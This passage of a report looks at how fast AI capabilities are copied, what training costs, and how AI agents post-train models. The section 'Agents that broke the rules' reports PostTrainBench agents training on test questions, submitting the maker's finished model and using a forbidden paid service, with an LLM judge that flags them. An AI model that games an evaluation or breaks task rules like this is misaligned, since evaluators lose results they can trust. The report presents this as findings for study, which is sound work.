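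The capability the rivals matched was also narrower than general intelligence. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared models on 1,273 medical exam questions. Clef's accuracy was 9 to 11 percentage points lower than that of the Qwen model it came from, when the Qwen model could generate text before choosing an answer. Liquid AI's d1 was 6 to 7 points behind the same Qwen model.

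TypeSafe had taken much longer. Almeida describes two years of secret work on a new architecture and a new training method. *The Decision Engine* reports a first funding round of $40 million, and AI Engineer adds that an Amazon programme offered the company up to $1 million in computing credits. TypeSafe's two years include setting up a company and deciding what to make, and the rivals may have begun before they saw Jev, so these times don't show that inventing a capability takes 45 times as long as copying it.

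Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, the founder of Convai Innovations, says he designed the architecture behind Jev a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2025 he published a model for estimating probabilities in sales conversations, along with its weights and data. Regardless of who had the idea first, Laya took nearly 18 months to build if counted from that publication, rather than three days.

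### DeepSeek-R1 and its price

OpenAI previewed o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where people compare anonymous answers, soon rated the two about equally. Counted from DeepSeek's founding in 2023, building R1 took about 18 months, and the company already had processors, staff and V3, the model that R1 started from.

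DeepSeek calculated its well-known training costs for V3 and R1 by assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It published the V3 figure in December 2024 and the R1 figure in *Nature* in September 2025.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
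| R1-Zero, a trial version trained only by reward | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $294,000 covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model. Including V3 itself brings the cost to $5.87 million, 20 times as much. Which figure applies depends on whether the builder already has a base model. Anyone can now download V3, so a newcomer could start from it too.

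The rent of $2 an hour is an assumption too, because DeepSeek used its own processors. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that outside estimates use, V3 would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, and the run would have occupied them for 57 days. If each processor cost $30,000, they cost $61 million in total. Processors last for years, so only part of that should be counted towards V3. If the purchase price is spread over four years, 57 days of use comes to about $2.4 million, before electricity, buildings and networking. A rent of $2 is therefore reasonable for a single run, but a company that wants to own its hardware needs far more money at the start.

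Like most widely quoted training costs, the $5.576 million covers only the final run. If V3's final run used about the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as Denain and Wu report for MiniMax and Z.ai, the company spent roughly $25 million to $45 million on research computing in all. This is a guess based on two other companies, and it excludes wages.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The servers were also used for other research, for answering users' questions and for trading by the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, so their total cost does not disprove the low price given for training V3, although some critics took it as proof that the price was false. Repeating the V3 run with the methods already known would cost close to $5.6 million, but building an organisation capable of developing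 V3 would cost many times that.

OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but accepted that the web pages it trained on contained text from those models. If this text helped, the 130 days partly reflect OpenAI's own work.

### Slower attempts

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. The company released its first model, Inkling, about 17 months later, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company acknowledged that Inkling wasn't the strongest model available and promoted it as easy for businesses to customise. It may never have tried to match the leaders, but even this well-connected new laboratory took more than a year to release a first model.

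Microsoft set up its AI division in March 2024 and launched its first advanced reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, about 27 months later, in June 2026. Republic World's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Thinking-1* lists six other models launched with it. The work may have taken so long partly because Microsoft took few shortcuts. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* says the model was trained on commercially licensed data, without distillation from other companies' models. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

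Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes the company's model as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so Microsoft would have caught up in four months, but this is Microsoft's own claim about a single test. For general quality, Microsoft cites raters who preferred its model to Sonnet 4.6, which is from a cheaper Anthropic line than Opus.

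Money and experience don't guarantee a release either. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 and postponed its release the following month, before setting up the new laboratory.

| Model | Catch-up time | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe) | | About 2 years |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 16 days after Jev | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days after o1's preview | 18 months |
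| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 9 months |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Claimed no match | 17 months |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | 4 months, by Microsoft's account | 27 months |

The short times in the table show how long existing organisations took to catch up. Counted from the start of the company or team, only Muse Spark took less than a year, and Meta's new laboratory, which built it, could use Meta's existing processors and experience with Llama.

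These build times are probably shorter than is typical, because all six models reached the public and companies rarely announce a model they gave up on after a year. Nobody knows what share of attempts succeed within a year.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

A more systematic way to measure catch-up is to compare all open-weight models with all closed ones. Researchers choose a test, or an index that combines several tests, and note when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached each score. The lag at that score is the difference between the dates. Here is an example with invented data for a single year:

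| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | January | April | 3 months |
| 50 | April | September | 5 months |
| 60 | August | Not by December | At least 4 months |

The two completed lags average four months. But if an open-weight model doesn't reach 60 until the following June, that lag will be ten months, and the average will rise to six. Leaving out unfinished lags therefore makes the average too low when open-weight models are falling further behind.

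The alternative is to divide the current gap in scores by how fast the best score is rising. If open-weight models are 5 points behind and the best score rises by 15 points a year, they are four months behind. This method uses the latest results, but the answer depends on how fast the best score rises. If it began rising by 30 points a year, the same gap would count as only two months, even though the open-weight models were no closer in ability.

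In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after the preview of o1, which is within this range, but only 46 days after o1's full release in December 2024.

A four-month lag measures the time between releases, not the time spent building the later model. Developers of open-weight models work at the same time as the leaders, often for years. The lag can also understate the leaders' advantage, because a company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it.

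For a government worried about a dangerous capability, though, the relevant figure is the lag between closed and open-weight releases. Once an open-weight model has the capability, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and nobody can withdraw it. By the institute's estimate for cyber tasks, a government has four to seven months to prepare after a closed model first shows the capability.

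### Reaching a score that no model had reached

Jev's rivals and DeepSeek knew their goal was achievable because another company had just achieved it. Measuring how fast a capability can appear without such an example requires a test that every existing model fails. The ARC Prize Foundation released one, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. In it, a model plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim as it plays. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

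In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The foundation ran both models with the same standard software, so these results are comparable. Astra also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. That score reflects both the model and those features, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

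The rise took about six months, and the developers had no stronger model to distil from. That makes it better evidence of fast progress at the frontier than any of the catch-up cases. But the six months began when the foundation released the test, long after Anthropic and OpenAI had started work on the abilities it measures. The release also gave developers a clear target, and they may have trained their models on similar games. Scores on the test could therefore have risen much faster than models' general ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

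The rise is weak evidence of what a newcomer could do. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows how much they spent on the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, but they had far larger budgets than TypeSafe or DeepSeek. Other developers now have a score to aim for, and if the four-month lag applies to this test, an open-weight model should reach 62.7% in about January 2027.

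## Having AI agents train the model

A new organisation takes a long time to build a model partly because few people know how to train one. AI agents can now do some of this work. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it give commands to a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. Given a base model, a test and a graphics processor, an agent can find training data, write the training program, run it and report a score without further help. It is less clear how much human skill this replaces, because people had prepared a lot in advance for the most successful experiment.

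### How the loop works

The agent starts by reading the model's scores and some of its wrong answers. It picks data and a method that might fix the problem, runs the training and evaluates the new model. If the score has gone up, the agent usually continues from the new model. Otherwise, it goes back to an older one. The agent works by trial and error because no formula predicts how a different dataset will change a test score.

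*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to make Google's base model Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. Before this training, the model solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent found a public set of worked programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and started LoRA training on 203,178 of them. This training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training, and tracked down a missing file that had stopped the evaluation. The model then scored 28.7% on the test. A last attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The agent's use of Opus 4.5 cost $4.62, and renting the processor would have cost at most $28.

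Karpathy's autoresearch project applies the same loop to pre-training. In March 2026, its AI agent's changes set two nanochat records, which together cut the training time by 18%. Agents had been much weaker at such work a year earlier. Rank and colleagues report that in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had achieved, even with hints.

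Pre-training suits the loop because the loss on unseen text shows whether a change helped, and a small nanochat model takes about five minutes to train. Post-training has no such quick check, according to *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system from ByteDance and three universities for agents that do this work. The stages of post-training measure loss on different scales, so the agent has to train the model and then run the full tests. In the paper's experiment, a typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes, so an agent could make far fewer attempts in a day.

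### Ten hours on one processor

PostTrainBench gives an agent one base model, one test and ten hours on a single H100. The agent gets no starter code, prescribed strategy or human help, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark. The benchmark uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests, so each agent does 28 runs. The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives average scores over the four models, in per cent. The makers' versions are the models that Alibaba, Hugging Face and Google released after their own post-training.

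| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
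| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Each test's weight in the average is proportional to

1 ÷ (makers' score − base model's score)

so tests on which the makers gained little count for more. Competition maths, for example, has three times the weight of function calling.

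Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but much of that gain required no new knowledge. The science questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right, but the base models scored only 8.5% because they often fail to answer in the required format. Training raised their score to about the level of guessing, which alone accounts for a quarter of the gain in the weighted average.

Putting a few examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the base models' score to 18.1%. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored 5 points higher, but that lead came entirely from function calling. On the other six tests taken together, they did slightly worse than base models with examples. In function calling, a model has to turn a request into a command that another program can run, with every value exactly right. Training improved this enormously, while examples in the prompt hardly helped.

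Agents did beat the models' makers in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, while Hugging Face's version scored 84%. Google and Hugging Face were building models for general use, though, and the agents had to do well on only one test. On the science questions, an agent's Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%, but with 448 questions, a two-point gap could easily be chance.

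All the agents relied mainly on fine-tuning with worked examples, and they put their effort into improving the data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, which Opus 4.6 used in 3% of its tasks and Sonnet 4.6 in a third. Many agents stopped long before their ten hours were up.

Even so, scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reached 27.9%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and use the right format. They think getting near 50% will probably take reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models, or new methods.

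### Agents that broke the rules

The rules forbid agents from training on the test questions or submitting a model other than the one they received, but several trained on test questions or close copies of them, and one gave up on training and submitted the maker's finished model. Another used a paid service to write training data after being told not to. It had noted the restriction earlier in the run, and Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction was no longer in the text the agent could see.

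To catch this, a separate language model acts as a judge and reads the code and data from each run. If it finds a violation, the run gets the untrained base model's score. Among the agents added later, the judge flagged 23 cases from five agents, including 12 in 84 runs by Opus 4.6. The judge can make mistakes, so some scores may still include undetected cheating and others may be unfairly low.

The evidence that more capable agents break more rules is weak. Rank and colleagues see a link because the agent with the best score also had the most violations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6%, and the judge found no violations in any of its runs.

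Some of the violations look more like carelessness than deceit. The public copy of the function-calling test stores its questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them as training data. The 89% result came from the same agent on the same test, so its reliability depends on whether the judge was right to clear it.

### Four agents and 32 processors

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents far more computing power, better tools and a harder goal. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight graphics processors, had to turn Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that was good at six things. The agents could see the model's score and every answer on one set of tests. A second set covered the same six abilities with different questions, and the agents weren't told it existed. The visible tests therefore worked like the validation set for the company's classifier,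 and the hidden ones like its test set.

After 104 hours, the base model's average rose from 15.9 to 67.3 on the visible tests and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden ones. The maker's version is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Alibaba released in July 2025.

| Ability | Agents' model, visible tests | Maker's version, visible tests | Agents' model, hidden tests | Maker's version, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
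| Mathematics | 38.4 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 63.0 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
| Programming | 51.1 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 70.4 | 64.1 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Following instructions | 85.2 | 84.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 95.6 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Average | 67.3 | 66.5 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The two averages are level, since the uncertainty on each difference is larger than the difference. The hidden tests matter most because the agents ran 255 full evaluations on the visible ones and could have produced a model that did well only on those questions. The agents' model scored 19 points lower on the hidden tests, but so did the maker's, which suggests that the hidden questions were harder.

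The tie depends largely on the text game, in which a model has to carry out household tasks step by step. The agents used recorded solutions to the game for training. Without the game, the maker's version would lead by 1.8 points on the visible tests and 1.2 on the hidden ones.

The comparison with the Instruct version also favored the agents' model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Instruct version doesn't do this as a separate step. Alibaba has its own reasoning model of this size, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which scored 80.5 on the visible tests and 63.0 on the hidden ones. The agents' model scored 13 to 15 points lower than that.

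Athanor's results still look far better than PostTrainBench's, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | PostTrainBench, March 2026 | Athanor, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Opus 4.6 (best of those tested) | Four copies of Opus 5.5 |
| GPU-hours per finished model | Up to 10 | 3,086 |
| Starter code | None | For three of the four main methods |
| Goal | One test at a time | Six abilities in one model |
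| Agents' average | 23.2 | 67.3 |
| Makers' average | 51.1 | 66.5 |

A newer agent, 300 times as much computing, and better tools could each explain a large part of the improvement, and nobody has run the experiments that would separate their effects.

### The recipe the agents settled on

Zhou and colleagues' system recorded which models each new model came from, so they could trace the final model back through every stage. All the methods were already known. These scores come from the visible tests during the experiment, when the limit on answer length was lower, so the last score is 66.1 instead of 67.3. The GPU-hours cover the stages that led to the final model, not the whole search.

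| Stage | Best score afterwards | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.1 | |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 49.7 | 185 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 306 |
| Merging models | 65.5 | 0 |
| Training on the model's own best answers, with further merging | 66.1 | 149 |

For the fine-tuning stage, each agent put together 300,000 to 600,000 examples within the first hour. Most came from AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions.

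The agents then used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Agent 3 made the most useful discovery of the experiment at this stage. Most of the tests had the model always choose the most probable next token, and Agent 3's fine-tuned model tended to get stuck repeating itself under this setting. Of the 351 programming answers that hit the length limit, 331 were loops. Reinforcement learning didn't help at first because the model chose its tokens partly at random during training, so it rarely got stuck and there were few loops to penalise.

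Agent 3 rewrote the program so that about a quarter of the training answers were generated by always choosing the most probable token. Loops then appeared in training, where they scored zero and so became less likely. On a small validation set, loops fell from 86 to 18, and the model's average on the visible tests rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Agent 3 had also rebuilt its set of training problems at the same time, so the program change may not account for all of the improvement. The other three agents were using the new program within six hours.

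Merging means averaging the parameters of several models. The best single model scored 61.7, and a weighted average of three agents' models scored 63.3. The agents then went further in the direction that training had taken:

new parameters = base parameters + f × (merged parameters − base parameters)

Setting f = 1 gives the merged model. If a parameter was 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the merged one, f = 1.2 makes it 0.62. Values of f from 1.2 to 1.3 raised the score on logic puzzles and slightly lowered the score on knowledge. Merging and extrapolation added almost 4 points without any training.

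For the last stage, the model answered each training problem four times, and the agents fine-tuned it on the shortest correct answer. The aim was to shorten its answers, because about 17% of its answers to logic puzzles hit the length limit. That share did not fall, because the model rarely solved the large puzzles and so had few correct answers to learn from. The stage took 149 GPU-hours and added 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

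### What the search cost

The agents' work cost about $11,800. GPU time cost $10,800, at $3.49 per GPU-hour, and the agents' use of Opus 5.5 cost $1,074. At the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier in this report, the total would be about $7,200.

Most of the money bought small improvements. The best score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the next six points cost about $8,000.

The stages in the table above add up to 640 GPU-hours, or about $2,200, excluding evaluation and one minor intermediate model. Someone who already had the recipe could therefore repeat it for roughly a fifth of the $11,800 spent finding it. The $11,800 doesn't include the work of building Athanor. Zhou and colleagues say they improved the system after each earlier experiment by reading through what the agents had done and removing whatever had slowed them down.

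### What the agents got for free

The agents started with working programs for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging. When Zhou and colleagues ran this starter code with its default settings and no agent, it raised the base model's score on the visible tests from 16.1 to 36.4. That is 20 of the 50 points that the agents' final model gained. On the hidden tests, the starter code accounts for 12 of the 38 points gained.

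The system also took over the work that tends to go wrong in large training runs. An agent could start a job with one command, and the system assigned the processors, stored the results and resumed the agent when the job was done. As a result, the agents spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning about what to do next. When the data centre took back three of the four machines, the operator restarted the agents on new ones from saved records.

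Stronger models also contributed indirectly. The rules barred the agents from using any other model as a teacher, but AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled consists of answers that a stronger model wrote. The experiment is therefore evidence of what agents can do when they have public data as well as a base model.

People gave the agents no research advice, but a message from the operator changed the course of the search. For the first 15.8 hours, the agents looked at one another's files without sharing any models. The operator then told them that only the team's best model would count. One agent fetched another agent's model 56 seconds later, and from hour 21 every new best score came from a model that combined several agents' work. The operator was only correcting an omission, since the rule had been set before the search began but left out of the agents' instructions.

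### Where the agents were weak

The agents were good at noticing problems with the form of their data. They dropped 1,093 examples that the program couldn't score, threw out solutions that were too long, and repaired a step that had marked every logic puzzle as a duplicate. But they rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent noticed that some supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

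They also tried few distinct ideas. They looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. All four agents chose the same main collection in the first hour, and none ever ran a controlled comparison with another collection. On the second day, Agent 3 noticed this and trained a new model from the base model on different data. It scored about 55 when the team's best was about 62, and Agent 3 abandoned it. The comparison was unfair because the team had spent a day and a half refining the other models.

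Four copies of the same agent may approach the problem too similarly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team of different agents might do better, but they haven't tested it. The agents in PostTrainBench also mostly stuck to one method, which is consistent with this idea. The Athanor result comes from one experiment with one small base model, so it is unclear how much the outcome would vary if someone repeated it.

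### How much human skill is still needed

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned the know-how of people who train models into a set of procedures and tools, and tested how much these help an agent. Before training, for example, the agent has to look at how the test presents its questions and check that the training examples match. It also has to do a small trial run before a large one, use one fixed training program, read 15 random answers after each evaluation, and record what it tried and why.

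They then ran PostTrainBench with and without these procedures, on an H20 processor instead of an H100. Codex and OpenCode are programs for running agents.

| Agent | Without procedures | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

DeepSeek, the weaker model, gained 7.5 points, about twice GPT-5.4's gain of 3.7. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, so its gain could be partly luck, although it appeared in both programs. Luck is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's larger gain.

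Yu and colleagues removed the procedures one group at a time to see which mattered, using only the Qwen3-4B base model. GPT-5.4 scored 32.6 with all of them and 26.7 with none. It scored 29.1 without the data procedures, but only 20.2 to 24.1 without any one of the training, evaluation or record-keeping groups, which is worse than with no procedures. The remaining instructions may have referred to steps that had been removed, or the scores may just be noisy. The effect on errors is easier to interpret. Without the evaluation procedures, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%.

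Zhou and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view about telling agents how to work. Earlier versions of Athanor made agents fill in a form for each recipe and get approval for each experiment, which Zhou and colleagues found held stronger agents back more than it helped them. They report this from experience, without measurements. The two views are compatible if written procedures mainly supply knowledge that weaker agents lack. Procedures should then become less useful as agents improve, while reliable tools stay useful.

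In both studies, agents worked toward a known kind of goal that was scored. Agents seem to need people more when the goal is open. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the findings from Athanor, where the agents carried out experiments well but had few ideas of their own.

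In all of these experiments, specialists chose the goal, built the tests and prepared the tools. None of the experiments measured what someone without that background could do with an agent, which matters more for how widely the ability to build models will spread. Zhou and colleagues expect that anyone with processors and an automatic way to score the behaviour they want will be able to have agents train a model for it. Even if they are right, producing a trustworthy score also takes skill.

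At the company with the inbox, an agent could clean the messages, compare a word-count classifier with a fine-tuned one, and train the better of the two. At PostTrainBench's prices, the agent and the processor together would cost at most about $60, instead of the $1,600 assumed earlier for two days of an engineer's time. But someone at the company would still have to decide what "urgent" means and pay for the labels. They would also have to keep some labelled messages for testing where the agent couldn't read them, because it might otherwise train on them, deliberately or not.

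## What cheaper model building implies for the pace of AI development

If agents can train models for a few thousand dollars, AI development as a whole might speed up. The argument is that lower costs let more people build models and let each laboratory run more experiments. Those experiments yield more improvements, some of which lower costs further and start the cycle again. Each step of this argument is partly right, but a large saving at one step can produce only a small gain at the next.

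### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise the photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. People with only $5 could now build the old classifier, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. People who still had $1,000 could build a better one, which they call the performance effect. They write a model's performance as

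p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better methods improve f_a. If everyone gets both improvements, small developers reach the old frontier, but the frontier has moved by the time they get there.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a figure that makes it possible to work out an example. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. They assume that more efficient methods have the same effect as more compute, so a 3-fold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points. Suppose two developers use the same methods, and one always has ten times as much compute as the other:

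| Year | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 115 |
| 1 | 107 | 122 |
| 2 | 114 | 129 |
| 3 | 121 | 136 |

The small developer reaches 115 after a little over two years and is still 15 points behind.

Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders' advantage to grow where the leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep their methods secret, and to shrink where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps there, and the same is probably true of sorting a company's messages.

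Since then, the leading companies have drawn closer to one another. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) reports that in March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481, a lead that means winning about 53% of direct comparisons under the usual rating formula. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Arena can also understate the leaders' advantage, because voters may not be able to tell strong models apart on everyday questions.

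Open-weight models still catch up much faster than the example predicts. They lag the leading models by about four months. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need two years to catch up if the compute required for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, and seven months even if it fell 60-fold, the highest estimate. The gap may be shorter partly because some developers of open-weight models have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute. Followers can also learn from the leaders' publications and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which Pilz and colleagues' basic model leaves out.

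### Why spending rises while costs fall

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this pays for data centres and the processors in them. Over the same period, the cost of a given level of capability fell at least several-fold by most estimates.

Both can be true because the companies are paying for models more capable than last year's. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. On the index above, that growth adds about 10 points a year, and a 3-fold gain in efficiency adds 7. A developer that stopped adding compute would lose more than half of its yearly progress, and rivals that kept spending would pull ahead. The efficiency gain is also a reason to spend more, because each dollar of training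 produces more capability.

The capital spending pays for data centres that also serve customers and run other software, so it doesn't measure training costs alone. It can't rise at this rate forever. Cunningham and colleagues say AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still finance most of their spending. They also cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

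Falling costs and rising budgets both speed up progress at the frontier. If budgets stopped rising, falling costs would still help, but on these figures progress would be less than half as fast.

### Do small experiments predict large models?

AI labs already spend most of their research compute on experiments, and cheaper training lets them run more. But an experiment on a small model is useful only if its result also holds for larger models. Many of Karpathy's improvements to small nanochat models carried over to larger ones, but some didn't.

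Small experiments can also understate the value of a good idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's finding that pre-training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. A researcher who tested new methods only on small models would miss most of their value.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how this could limit AI agents that do research. In their extreme example,

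capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 then changes nothing until the developer gets more compute. In such a world, agents could invent far better methods and still have to wait for more processors.

They also offer a less restrictive explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large models. If compute stopped growing, developers might look for other methods and find them. The existing data can't show which explanation is right, because they come from a period when compute was growing fast.

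It is also unclear how much having more people build models adds to progress at the frontier. Anyone who can rent the processors can enter the modded-nanogpt contest, where most of the speed-up came from existing ideas, though the Muon optimizer was an important exception. Cheap experiments seem to help outsiders mainly to apply known ideas, and occasionally to discover something useful to the whole field.

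### What happens to the rest of the project

Suppose that building models takes up 30% of a research project. The rest is choosing the question, getting data, checking the results and deciding what to do with them. If building becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so it goes only 1.37 times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

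where p is the share of the project that speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Building's share of the project | Building twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The gains also shrink quickly. After the first tenfold speed-up, model building takes up only 4% of the shortened project, so a second tenfold speed-up would shorten the project by less than another 4%.

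Software development shows a similar pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI tools. They compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

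Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports corresponding increases of 50% for projects and 30% for releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but none in total usage. For the latest tools alone, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

Amdahl's law can reproduce the main result if coding was about 36% of the work, since making that share 2.8 times faster would raise releases 1.3-fold. That share is plausible, but it is calculated from the result, so the match isn't an independent test of the law. A commit is also a poor unit of work, because AI tools may lead developers to save smaller changes more often.

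Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people have become the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort that developers use rises by only about 2.5%. An elasticity of zero would mean that every release needs the two in fixed proportions, while an elasticity above one would mean that AI could eventually do nearly all the work.

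Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the typical estimate was about four times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint.

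Amdahl's law can underestimate the speedup, though, because it assumes that the steps of a project stay the same. A team whose experiments take almost no effort can run twenty of them instead of arguing about which one to run, and agents can take over some of the reviewing. Computing power may then become the main limit, instead of people's time. In the Athanor experiment, agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish.

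### Evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic

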